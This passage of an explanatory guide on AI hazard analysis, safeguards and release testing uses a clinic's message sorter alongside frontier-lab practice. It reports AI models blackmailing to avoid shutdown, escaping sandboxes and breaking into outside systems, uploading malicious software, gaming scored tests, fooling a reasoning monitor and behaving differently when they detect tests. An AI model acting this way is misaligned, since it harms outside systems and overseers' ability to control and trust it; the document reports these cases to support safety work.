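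It is less clear whether companies would adopt the methods. For the 2022 study, researchers interviewed 30 practitioners at six companies between June and August of that year. Most practitioners began an assessment by mapping possible harms through reading, brainstorming or lists of questions. Engineers then ran tests, some of them adversarial. The interviewer explained each safety method in about five minutes, using a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA, and then discussed it for ten. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) reports that practitioners particularly valued that STPA starts from harms. But practitioners who liked a method after 15 minutes might still never find time to use it.

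Practitioners' accounts of their own companies suggest that many wouldn't delay a launch to reduce risks. One ethics analyst said that it was hard to get product teams to reduce risks "because they just want to launch the product". In an earlier study based on eight interviews, Martelaro and colleagues concluded that existing hazard analysis tools could not readily support machine learning, and they also blamed weak incentives and the pace of the industry. Requiring a hazard log before a team can get approval might help with the incentives and the pace, which better diagrams won't change.

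*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) is meant to make the cause-tracing step easier for people who run systems containing AI. It describes a simple arrangement in which humans control a process that includes an AI model, and lists ways the AI could make each part fail. For example, a person may notice a problem but give the right command too late, because the AI acts faster than people can follow. Another possibility is that an AI whose goals differ from the ones its designers intended may obey a shutdown command only when this doesn't interfere with its own goals.

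The prompt about speed is useful even for the clinic's modest system. A manager who discovers on Friday a fault that began on Monday has to search several thousand messages for the urgent ones. Barrett and colleagues demonstrated their prompts on an intelligence agency's use of AI agents to monitor chats. They didn't compare the results with another method's, and their list doesn't yet cover groups of interacting agents or an AI that changes its own training.

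### What the frontier laboratories describe

Mylius examined the safety frameworks in which Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI set out how they will manage severe risks. Mylius found references to workshops with experts, internal discussions and forecasting, but no systematic method for finding hazards. Without such a method, Mylius argues, a company can't be confident that its safety argument covers every significant risk.

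The finding probably still held in mid-2026. Carlucci and colleagues didn't check it directly, but they used newer documents, including Anthropic's February 2026 policy, and they describe model-focused assurance as the dominant approach. They recommend that developers start using methods such as STPA alongside it. They also applied a related method, designed for early plans, to the published frameworks and the law, and found that these documents named someone who could expand a model's use inside the company before a full audit, but no one with the matching power to restrict it.

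Both studies concern what the companies publish. A laboratory could run thorough analyses in private, and Carlucci and colleagues note that people the documents don't mention may exist. Google has taught STPA to its own engineers since 2021, so it has the expertise. A company that does this work would lose little by naming its method, and outsiders could then judge the method as well as the conclusions.

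### Cost, judgement and blind spots

The time an analysis takes depends mostly on its scope. *STPA for Program Management* (2025) describes a small analysis of a programme that selected training materials on generative AI. Two facilitators and the programme's owner met for about an hour a week over four months, and the work took about 50 hours in total. The presenters called the result accurate but "not exhaustive". If the clinic spent 50 hours and prevented a tenth of the 260 delays to urgent messages expected each year at a 5 percent miss rate, it would spend about two hours for each delay prevented in the first year. That seems worthwhile, although a reduction of a tenth isn't guaranteed.

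A team that is short of time can trace causes only for the unsafe commands that lead to the worst losses, though Mylius notes that the team still needs a detailed diagram of the system. Carlucci and colleagues used a language model to draft possible causes for each unsafe command, then reviewed the output themselves. They warn that using a model this way can skew which causes people consider, so a team should probably write its own list before looking at the model's.

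The result also depends on who does the analysis. Carlucci and colleagues accept that different analysts would plausibly draw different diagrams from the same sources and find different hazards. They consider this normal for methods that rely on judgement, and note that others can at least inspect the analysts' choices. That is fair, but a well-documented diagram can still miss a hazard that another analyst would have found, and a patient could be harmed as a result. Training should narrow the differences. Google began with a class of 40 people in 2021, moved to instructor-led sessions based on existing material, and then saw that it needed its own course. The clinic could have two people draw the system separately and compare the results. If they disagree about who commands whom, staff may well be confused about it too.

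STPA doesn't give probabilities. *RL-STPA* (2026), which adapts it to systems that learn by trial and error, describes it as a worst-case method. Carlucci and colleagues argue that putting a probability on catastrophic loss of control over AI would be false precision, because there are no past cases to count and no agreed way to break the event into steps. The clinic, by contrast, has thousands of old messages and can measure how often the sorter misses an urgent one. It doesn't need that rate to find hazards, but it will need it to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The occurrence scores in an FMEA are no substitute, because they are mostly guesses until the system is built.

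The hardest objection to answer is that analysts can't test a command they have left off the diagram. Barrett and colleagues know of no method that guarantees finding every hazard. STPA reduces the problem because analysts don't need to imagine a particular fault before asking what happens if the manager switches the sorter off too late, but they can ask this only if the manager is on the diagram.

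Slow changes are also easy to miss. Carlucci and colleagues used another method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, to study how ordinary variations in people's work can combine to create a danger even when nothing has failed. At the clinic, the nurse might skim the routine pile a little faster each month because it rarely contains anything urgent. Patients might learn that the words "chest pain" get a quick reply and start using them for sore throats, until the urgent pile is too long to read promptly. The clinic's diagram shows patients only as people who receive replies. If the analysts redrew it with patients as controllers, who choose their words according to how quickly the clinic answers, they could find this hazard before the first message arrived.

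## Turning hazards into requirements and safeguards

The clinic's hazard log has an entry for a translation program that leaves out a symptom, but the entry has no safeguard yet. Before choosing one, the project team needs a *requirement*, a testable statement of what the system must do. "The sorter must handle translated messages safely" is too vague, because two testers could look at the same results and disagree about whether the sorter had passed.

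The team derives the requirements from the hazard, an urgent message that sits unread for longer than is safe. If the clinicians set the limit at 24 hours, the whole system must get every urgent message to a clinician within 24 hours of its arrival. The sorter might have to put at least 99 percent of urgent messages in the urgent pile, while other software and staff deal with the rest. The limit also determines which safeguards can work. With a four-hour limit, the nurse who skims the routine pile each evening would be too late for a message sent at breakfast.

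The next table continues three entries from the hazard analysis.

| Cause | Requirement | Safeguard | Test | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The translation leaves out a symptom | The sorter flags at least 99% of urgent messages in each of the patients' main languages | The sorter reads the original text as well as the translation | Send urgent messages in those languages through the whole system | Head of nursing |
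| The messaging software loses the urgent mark | Every message marked urgent appears in the urgent pile within five minutes | A program compares the sorter's records with the pile and raises an alarm | Delete some marks in a test copy | IT manager |
| The manager doesn't hear about missed messages | The manager learns of every miss that a clinician finds within a day | A "should have been urgent" button in the inbox | Ask clinicians to report some test messages | Clinic manager |

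The National Academies want developers to specify each safety measure together with how they will test it. This exposes vague requirements early, because nobody can write a test for them. Each hazard entry also needs an owner with enough authority to act on it. If the head of nursing can't make the supplier change how the sorter reads messages, the entry needs a different owner.

### Which safeguards to try first

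Safety engineers have an order of preference for safeguards. The US military standard puts removing the hazard first and leaves signs, procedures and training until last. For the clinic, the order could look like this:

1. **Remove the hazard.** Clinicians read every message on the day it arrives, so no pile has a dangerous wait.
2. **Limit what the system can do.** The sorter may move a message up the queue but never down, so a missed message waits about as long as it would have without a sorter.
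3. **Add automatic checks.** A software rule puts every message containing "chest pain" in the urgent pile.
4. **Rely on people and warnings.** A nurse skims the routine pile, and a notice tells patients to phone in an emergency.

Measures near the top of the list depend less on someone noticing a problem and acting in time. A software rule misses many messages, but it works equally well at any time of the week. A notice helps only patients who read it and recognise their own symptoms as an emergency.

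The best option may be impractical. Reading 10,000 messages a week on the day they arrive could take more clinicians than the clinic has, and it would make the sorter largely pointless. The team can then choose an option lower on the list, but it should record why it rejected each higher one. Otherwise it will be tempted to go straight to the notice, which takes almost no effort.

Developers of large models can sometimes limit what a model knows. Anthropic has studied a way to train a language model so that knowledge with both harmless and dangerous uses sits in separate modules, which developers can switch off for some users.

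### AMLAS: requirements for data and models

A team also needs to decide what to require of a model or its training data, which an order of preference doesn't specify. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), developed at the University of York, sets out a six-stage method for this.

In the first step, *scoping*, the team decides which of the system's safety requirements the model has to meet and words them without machine-learning terms. In the York example, when a self-driving car is 50 metres from a crossing, its object detector must identify pedestrians on or near the crossing in their correct positions. If a conventional component or a person backs up the model, the team can relax the model's requirements, as long as it allows for the backup's own weaknesses.

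In the second stage, the team turns these into *model requirements* that it can measure. For instance, the box that the car's model draws around a pedestrian may be no more than 10 percent larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would fit. The requirements must cover both performance and robustness, the model's ability to handle inputs that differ somewhat from its training examples. At the clinic, 99 percent is a performance requirement, and a robustness requirement might be that the sorter still flags chest pain when the patient misspells it or mentions it in the last line. Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for such requirements because it treats all errors alike, even though misreading a 40 mph sign as 70 is much more dangerous than misreading it as 30.

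The third stage is *data management*. Hawkins and colleagues require the team to specify four properties of the data:

- **Relevance:** the examples resemble what the system will receive. The clinic needs its own patients' messages, not posts from a health forum.
- **Completeness:** the examples cover the conditions of use. With 43 road signs, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction, there are 16,856 combinations. No team can fill every gap in a realistic system, so it has to list the gaps and explain why they are acceptable.
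- **Accuracy:** the labels are right. One model for reading eye scans made 30 percent fewer errors when three specialists settled their disagreements instead of taking a majority vote.
- **Balance:** no important group is scarce. Men made up 93.6 percent of the patients in the data for a DeepMind model that detects acute kidney failure.

Accuracy could be the clinic's biggest problem. If two clinicians disagree about the urgency of 5 percent of messages, the team can't tell whether a sorter misses 1 percent of the urgent ones. The clinicians have to agree on what "urgent" means before the team can test the requirement.

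In the fourth stage, *model learning*, developers train several candidate models, test them on data they did not train on, and choose the one that best meets the requirements. If none is good enough, they go back to the data or the requirements. The fifth stage, *verification*, tests the model on further data, collected by a team whose aim is to find realistic ways to make it fail. The developers must not see this data, because they could then fix the particular examples without fixing the general weakness. In the sixth stage, *deployment*, engineers put the model into the full system and test the combination. The clinic might discover only then that its messaging software loses urgent marks.

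*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applied the method to an emergency brake that detects pedestrians, reports that it produces 34 pieces of safety evidence. That is a lot of paperwork for a group of clinics. Hawkins and colleagues also meant the method mainly for models that learn from labelled examples before release, whereas the clinics rent a language model and can't inspect most of its training data. They can still set requirements for the model, the examples they use to adapt it, and the test data, but they depend on the developer's safeguards for everything else.

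### Safeguards in the training data

Developers of downloadable models have a strong reason to put safeguards in the training data. Anyone who downloads such a model can run it without the developer's filters and monitoring, and the developer can't recall it.

Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a downloadable model released in October 2026. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot had traced the model's hacking skill to security content mixed into general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. The company removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

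Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. A version trained with the data left in solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, and the released version solved 81 percent. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3 percent (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Removing the data therefore cancelled only about a sixth of the increase over Kimi K3.

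The likely reason is that hacking draws heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Limiting what a system can do ranks high in the order of preference, but this limit left most of the hacking capability in place. A team can't assume that a safeguard is strong because it belongs to a preferred category. Moonshot did train a version without the safeguard for comparison, so it knows how much the safeguard achieved. Review boards should ask other developers for the same comparison.

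### Safeguards in training

A developer can also train a model to behave differently without changing what it knows. Anthropic tried this after finding that its Claude models sometimes misbehaved in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas. Its rate of misbehaviour in the test dilemmas fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also showed the AI explaining its values, the rate fell to about 3 percent.

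However, training on cases like the test didn't reduce misbehaviour on automated audits that covered other situations. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes the problem harder to detect without making the model much safer. They had more success with examples in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice. These improved the test score as much as a set of test-like examples 28 times as large, and the resulting model also did better on an audit.

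The clinic could make the same mistake on a smaller scale. Suppose the sorter misses 50 urgent messages in a trial, and the supplier trains it on those 50 and repeats the trial. The score will improve even if the sorter is no better at recognising an unfamiliar description of a stroke. The clinic needs messages the supplier has never seen to test whether the sorter has improved at that.

Some developers write down how a model should behave before they train it. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on texts discussing such a specification before the usual training on examples of good behaviour. They found that two models given identical examples could learn different values if the earlier texts discussed different specifications.

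Microsoft published a draft of such a specification, Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, in September 2026. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the draft runs to 37 pages and should guide the development of models from 2027. Under the draft, models must never resist correction or shutdown and must communicate in ways that people can understand (Deccan Chronicle, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026), and any violation counts as a failure.

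These rules resemble the safety requirements that engineers write for a machine, though some are easier to test than others. Testers can order a model to stop halfway through many different tasks and count how often it carries on. To test whether people can understand a model, testers would first have to decide which people need to understand it and how well. Counting every violation as a failure is a good rule because finishing a task doesn't make up for resisting shutdown. It is too early to know how well models trained on the code will follow it.

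### Safeguards around the model

The remaining safeguards are in the software and the organisation around the model, and the best choice changes as the work progresses. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, combines training for good behaviour with isolated computing environments, filters that block dangerous requests or actions, and monitoring. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it can't yet trust the model's behaviour. Employees who use the model for real work need it to have access to company code and messages, so OpenAI tests its behaviour before letting it out of isolation and then monitors it closely. After release, the company also has to deal with public users who try to misuse it.

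OpenAI tightened these measures after one of its models escaped its isolated environment in July 2026 and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI concluded isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models.

The clinic can also change its safeguards from stage to stage. While building the sorter, the team can use only old messages, so that no error affects a patient. During a trial, staff can also sort every live message by hand. Once they stop sorting by hand, patients depend on the remaining checks.

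### How much a second check adds

A sorter that just meets the 99 percent requirement misses 1 percent of urgent messages. With 100 urgent messages a week, it misses one a week, or 52 a year. Suppose the clinic adds a second check that catches 80 percent of the messages it is tested on. If the two checks fail independently, the second misses a fifth of the 52, or about 10 a year.

But the same message can defeat both checks. A patient who writes "a bit tired, no rush" during a heart attack may mislead a nurse as easily as a model. If half the sorter's misses are of this kind, 26 a year get through whatever the second check does. It catches 80 percent of the other 26 and misses about 5, so the total is about 31. In general, if the sorter misses *M* messages, a share *s* of them defeats both checks, and the second check catches a share *c* of the rest, the number left is:

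*M* × [*s* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *c*)]

With *s* at one half, the clinic would still miss 26 messages a year even if the second check caught all the others. It would gain more by finding out why some messages get past both checks than by making the second check more thorough. If the translation program omits a symptom, a nurse who reads only the translation won't see it, but one who can read the original might. A second language model may not help much either, because it may have learned from similar text and make similar mistakes.

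OpenAI's July incident also involved a shared cause. According to the Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the model reached the internet through an internal service for fetching software packages, and agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged messages through the same service. The barrier between agents and the barrier to the internet both depended on this service, though they would have looked like two safeguards on a diagram. Teams can look for such problems by listing the software, data and staff that each safeguard depends on and checking for anything that appears more than once.

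### Why a human check adds less than planned

People often follow a computer's suggestion even when they have the information to see that it is wrong, a tendency called *automation bias*. In a 2023 experiment by the radiologist Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing suggestions that they thought came from an AI system. The least experienced group was right about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only about 20 percent when it was wrong. Even in the most experienced group, accuracy fell from 82 to 46 percent.

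A message's place in the routine pile implies to the clinic's nurse that it can wait, even without a written suggestion. The nurse's task is also more tedious. If 500 messages a week go in the urgent pile, the other 9,500 go in the routine pile, and only one of those is urgent. Checking the routine pile would mean reading nearly 1,400 messages an evening, which would take almost four hours at ten seconds each.

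Developers also need to act quickly once they notice a problem. In September 2026, OpenAI's monitoring detected within 15 minutes that an agent in training was sending questions to an outside chatbot. A person began investigating three minutes later, but the work stopped only after two and a half hours, as 日本時事新聞 reports. OpenAI now stops the work automatically if its monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and a central control can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

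The clinic can make the nurse's job more manageable by having software pick out the 100 or so messages each evening that the sorter labelled routine with the least confidence. This would miss any urgent message that the sorter labelled routine with high confidence, so the nurse should also read a random sample of the rest. The clinic can measure how well this check works by hiding old urgent messages in the pile and counting how many the nurse finds. It should use messages that the sorter got wrong, because a nurse who spots 80 percent of ordinary urgent messages may spot far fewer of those.

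Hawkins and colleagues want teams to account for automation bias when they set the model's performance requirements. If the nurse finds only 40 percent of the sorter's misses, and the clinic still wants no more than about 10 missed messages a year, the sorter can miss only about 17 a year. Its miss rate would have to be about 0.3 percent instead of 1 percent, and the team should learn this before the design gate.

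## Setting the release test and knowing how much testing is enough

The clinic's sorter must put at least 99 percent of urgent messages in the urgent pile, but testers can't observe that rate directly because they see only how the sorter handles the messages they try. Before testing, the team therefore needs to set an *acceptance criterion*, the result the system must reach to be released. For example, the criterion could be "no misses in 299 urgent messages drawn at random from last year's".

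Suppose the team runs the test first and discusses the pass criterion afterwards. The sorter misses four of the 299 messages, or 1.3 percent. Someone points out that one of the four patients also phoned, and that clinicians had disagreed about the urgency of another message. Without those two, the rate is 0.7 percent, which looks like a pass. Both objections may be reasonable, but nobody looks for similar objections to the 295 messages that the sorter got right. The team should settle before the test which messages count, who decides whether they are urgent, how many misses it will allow, and what happens if the sorter fails.

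Frontier laboratories do some of this when they test for dangerous capabilities. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company sets in advance the scores that suggest a model may have reached a higher risk tier, then makes a "holistic judgment" that also considers red-teaming and expert advice. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complained about this aspect of Anthropic's biological tests of Claude Mythos 5.2. He agreed that the model had not reached the company's second threshold for biological weapons, but wanted to know what score would have counted as reaching it. Some judgement is unavoidable, because no single test measures the ability to build a weapon. A company could still name a score at which it will assume the model has reached the threshold unless someone shows otherwise.

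### Choosing the limit

The clinic could compare the sorter with its present process. If receptionists now sort by hand and miss 3 percent of urgent messages, or 156 a year, a sorter that missed 2 percent would be an improvement. But few organisations have measured their own error rate, so clinicians would first have to reread a large sample of old messages. If the present process is bad, a sorter could also beat it and still miss too many messages. And the sorter may miss different messages than people do, including some that any receptionist would have caught.

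An absolute limit is based instead on the expected harm. At a miss rate of 1 percent, the sorter misses 52 urgent messages a year. If one in a hundred of those delays causes lasting injury, about one patient is injured every two years, and the head of the clinics can decide whether that is tolerable. However, an absolute limit can rule out a sorter that would do better than the receptionists.

British safety regulators ask for risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable". An organisation must keep adding safeguards until the next one would take far more time or money than the harm it prevents could justify. Suppose a nurse spends 17 minutes an evening on the 100 messages the sorter was least sure were routine, and catches 40 percent of the misses. That takes about 100 hours a year and catches 21 messages, or about five hours each, which is clearly worth doing. Reading the whole routine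 pile would take about 1,400 hours. If that caught 80 percent of the misses, each extra message caught would take about 60 hours, and preventing one lasting injury would take more than three years of full-time work. Reasonable people could disagree about whether that is worth doing, and the nurse might prevent more harm by doing something else.

The clinic can combine the three approaches. The sorter must stay within the absolute limit on risk and do at least as well as the receptionists, and the team then looks for further reductions in risk that are worth the effort and expense. If the sorter does better than the receptionists but still exceeds the limit, the receptionists exceed it too, so the clinic has a problem whether or not it buys the sorter. Other companies, such as Waymo with its driverless taxis, also use several criteria at once.

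### How many messages the clinic needs

Suppose the sorter's true miss rate is 1 percent. Its chance of getting one urgent message right is 0.99, so its chance of getting *n* right in a row is 0.99 to the power of *n*. This is just over 5 percent for 298 messages and just under 5 percent for 299. A sorter that misses 1 percent or more would therefore get through 299 messages without a miss less than one time in twenty. Statisticians describe 299 messages without a miss as giving a 95 percent upper limit of 1 percent on the miss rate.

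For any miss rate *p*, the calculation is:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*. The upper limit on the miss rate after *n* messages with no misses is therefore about 3/*n*. To show a miss rate below 0.1 percent, the clinic would need about 3,000 urgent messages, or 30 weeks' worth. The 95 percent confidence level is a convention, and a clinic that wanted 99 percent confidence in the 1 percent limit would need 459 messages instead of 299.

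A test that allows no misses is short, but it often fails good sorters. The team can allow one or two misses if it tests more messages, as the next table shows. The last two columns give the chance that a sorter passes if its true miss rate is well below the limit.

| Misses allowed | Urgent messages needed | Weeks of urgent traffic | Passes if it misses 0.5% | Passes if it misses 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
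| 0 | 299 | 3 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 5 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 6 | 39% | 97% |

With the shortest test, the clinic has about a one-in-four chance of rejecting a sorter with a miss rate one-tenth of the limit. Testing on three more weeks of messages nearly removes that risk. A sorter that misses 0.5 percent will probably fail any of the three tests, so a supplier that wants to pass has to aim for a miss rate well below the limit.

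The team has to pick a row before it starts testing. If it tests 299 messages and continues to 473 after finding one miss, a sorter whose miss rate is exactly at the 1 percent limit has two chances to pass, and its total chance of passing rises from 5 percent to nearly 8 percent.

The calculation also requires a random sample of urgent messages. Only one message in a hundred is urgent, so clinicians would have to read about 30,000 old messages to find 299, which would take 83 hours at ten seconds each. Using only the messages that staff treated as urgent at the time would save work but leave out the ones they overlooked, which may be the hardest for the sorter too. Ten messages from one patient about the same rash also give the team less information than ten from different patients. Only about 60 of the 299 would come from second-language patients, which is too few to show that the sorter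 works for them.

### The trap of retesting

A supplier whose sorter fails will usually change something and send a new version. Suppose it sends ten versions, each with a true miss rate of exactly 1 percent, and the clinic tests each on 299 fresh messages. Each version has a 95 percent chance of failing. The chance that all ten fail is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 percent, so the chance that at least one passes is about 40 percent. The clinic would then release a sorter with the same miss rate as the versions it rejected.

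A team can make this mistake even when everyone acts honestly, especially if the report to the review board describes only the final test. The board should see every attempt. The team can also decide in advance how many attempts it will allow and make each one stricter. Keeping the total chance of a lucky pass at 5 percent over ten attempts would require 528 messages without a miss in each test.

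Reusing the same 299 messages saves work, but the supplier could train its sorter on the ones it missed. So the clinic should report only the number of misses and keep the messages to itself.

Repeated testing does less harm when testers are looking for a dangerous capability, because they go by the highest score, and a lucky high score makes them overly cautious. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 explains that the company generally tests several versions saved during training, and considers the trend as well as the scores of the versions it might release.

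### What each kind of test can show

The clinic can run five kinds of test before full release.

| Test | What the clinic could learn | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark: a fixed set of scored tasks | Which supplier's model reads medical English best | How its own patients write |
| Red-teaming: people try to make the system fail | Which messages can fool the sorter | How often patients send such messages |
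| Simulation: past or invented cases go through the system | The miss rate on last year's messages | New kinds of message, and what staff do with the piles |
| Silent running: the sorter handles live messages while staff sort by hand without seeing its answers | Lost marks, odd formats and this month's mix of complaints | Whether staff come to rely on it too much |
| Small trial: one clinic uses the sorter for real | How nurses and clinicians behave | Rare misses |

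Benchmarks are best for comparing versions, because every version gets the same tasks. On most of its cybersecurity benchmarks, Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 was somewhat more capable than Opus 4.7 when both were tested without safeguards, and about equally capable when both were tested with them. Testing both ways separates the effect of the model from the effect of the safeguards, which a single score for the finished product would combine.

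For the same release, Anthropic ran a one-week live *bug bounty*, which rewards outsiders for finding flaws. Participants tried prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that an AI agent reads so that the agent obeys them. Across its agent tests, Anthropic found the new model less resistant to such attacks than Opus 4.7 in several settings, though safeguards closed the gap in practice. A bounty can show that an attack works, but an unclaimed reward is weaker evidence that no attack would, because real attackers can take longer than a week.

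OpenAI's *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* (June 2026) describes a way to estimate, before release, how often a new model will misbehave. Researchers take past conversations with users, remove identifying details, keep the beginning of each conversation and let the new model continue it. The clinic could do much the same with last year's messages. It would have an advantage, because a patient's message doesn't depend on what the sorter did with the previous one, whereas a user's next question depends on the chatbot's last answer.

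Silent running takes the most staff time because people also do all the old work. Anthropic did something similar with recorded events when it checked whether its safeguards would have stopped three real incidents in which its models attacked outside systems. It found that one set of filters would have blocked all three and another would have blocked two. A new monitor that reads the model's reasoning would have missed the most serious incident, because the model's argument that it was in a simulation led the monitor to the same conclusion. Using recordings put no one at risk, but they contain only incidents the company already knew about.

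A trial shows what people do with a system. In Anthropic's trial of Mythos 5.2, as Mowshowitz quotes it, 16 participants worked on a problem about viruses that infect bacteria and 16 on one about rare earths. Thirteen of the first group and 14 of the second said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without it, compared with 8.4 days for the work done with Opus 5.5. Even so, no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The participants' answers alone would have made the model look more dangerous than the quality of their plans did, so it helps that Anthropic measured both.

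A small trial reveals little about rare errors. If one clinic receives a tenth of the messages and tries the sorter for four weeks, it will see about 40 urgent messages. Even if the sorter misses none of them, its true miss rate could still be 7 percent. The trial should therefore come after the 299-message test, and its criteria should cover what staff do, such as how quickly they open urgent messages and whether the nurse keeps up the evening check.

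### Cases that nobody thought to test

A large sample of tests doesn't help if it leaves out the situation that causes the harm. In four incidents that Anthropic investigated in 2026, Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it open. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to the public library that most Python programs get their components from. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password or key leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database.

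Anthropic had seen no sign of misbehaviour this serious in its checks before release. It had never tested its models on an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved using only the permitted targets. When it later built one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of runs. At that rate, three runs would have had about a 99 percent chance of exposing the problem. More runs of its existing tests would not have supplied this case. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, misbehaved in about 30 percent of runs. Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low" instead of "very low". Its August 2026 Risk Report attributes the change to greater uncertainty after such incidents.

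The clinic needs random messages to measure the miss rate, and it also needs test cases written for each entry in the hazard log. A random sample of 299 might contain no message in which the translation program drops a symptom, even though that could be the most likely way for someone to die. The two sets of results should stay separate, because adding 50 messages chosen for their difficulty to the random sample would make the 3/*n* calculation invalid.

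Incidents are a good source of new test cases. After an AI model built for long tasks caused incidents inside OpenAI, the company paused internal use of the model and turned the observed failures into tests. It found that improvements on these tests led to safer behaviour in real use. OpenAI also wants tests to run as long as real tasks do, since a model that behaves well for ten minutes may behave badly after ten hours.

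Past conversations help with ordinary cases for the same reason, but few outsiders have them. As OpenAI acknowledges, user conversations are private, so the most informative evidence about a leading model often depends on data that only its developer holds. A clinic, however, owns the messages that matter most for its own decision and can test any supplier's model on them.

### Scores that are too high or too low

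A benchmark is *saturated* when most good systems score near the top, and it then does little to show which is better. If three suppliers' sorters each sort all 200 messages in a public test correctly, the upper limit on each one's miss rate is still 1.5 percent. One of them could miss 0.1 percent of urgent messages and another 1 percent. The clinic would need more messages, or harder ones, to tell them apart.

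A high score can also come from flaws in the test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave an Anthropic model a programming task with known weaknesses in its scoring. The model moved an unusual amount of work outside the measured part of the program and tuned its solution to the test cases. Someone reading only the score would have mistaken this for skill at making programs fast.

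A low score can understate what a model could do in the wrong hands, because someone with better tools or more time might get dangerous help that the tester couldn't. OpenAI therefore treats the result of a single round of capability testing as a lower bound. It adds safety margins, and has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule that out. Anthropic's trial shows why margins are needed, since the teams had trouble with the software around the model and a group with better tools might have produced better plans.

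The clinic would make the same kind of mistake if it tested the sorter under unusually good conditions. A miss rate measured on a quiet afternoon, with clean text and a working translation program, is a lower bound on the clinic's rate in January.

### Models that recognise a test

Language models can often tell when they are being tested, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*. This matters if they then behave differently, like a driver who keeps to the speed limit only during the driving exam.

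For Anthropic's November 2026 system card, an investigator with tools for reading a model's internal activity examined transcripts of automated safety audits, and a judge scored each from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a concrete choice. Claude Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little or no indication of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. This is a serious gap because readers can't correct a safety score without knowing which way it is wrong.

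Adding or removing a clue that the model is in a test gives more direct evidence. peralice placed models in a programming environment designed to tempt them to cheat, and in some runs added one line describing the environment as part of a benchmark that measures agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2, which is Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, cheated in 34 percent of runs without the line and 7 percent with it. The rates for Fable 5.1 were 57 and 53 percent. This was a couple of days' work on one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative, but the drop for Fable 5.2 is large enough to take seriously.

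OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the opposite direction in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. They studied agents that meet a warning, a restriction or an obstacle during a long task, and all six models handled these situations worse in tests than in comparable real use. Telling an agent that it was in a test had no significant effect, but telling it what the test measured did, and correct and incorrect descriptions shifted the results in opposite ways. For instance, an agent that thinks a test measures persistence might push past a restriction that it would respect in real use.

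The two findings may be compatible. peralice's added line revealed that the benchmark measured behaviour, which is part of its purpose. Fable 5.2 may have responded to that information and not to the word "benchmark". Checking this would require a version of the line that leaves out the purpose.

Older work also suggests that a model can recognise a test without acting on it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) separated test prompts from real ones, though not perfectly, by reading the internal activity of all six models it examined. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which models that said they were in a test behaved much as they otherwise would. Anthropic likewise judged in May 2026 that awareness had only modest effects on Opus 4.8. These results are reassuring about those models,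 but Fable 5.1 and 5.2 differ so much that nobody should assume the next model will be the same. At least one outside evaluator has declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model too often talked about being tested.

Testers have a few ways to deal with models that can identify tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), which has co-authors from the UK AI Security Institute, measures how easily models can identify a given test, so developers can find and repair the tests that are easiest to spot. Researchers with access to a model's internals can suppress the signs of test awareness and run the test again. Anyone can run the same cases with and without a clue that they are tests, and the team can set in advance the largest difference in results it will accept, as it does for misses.

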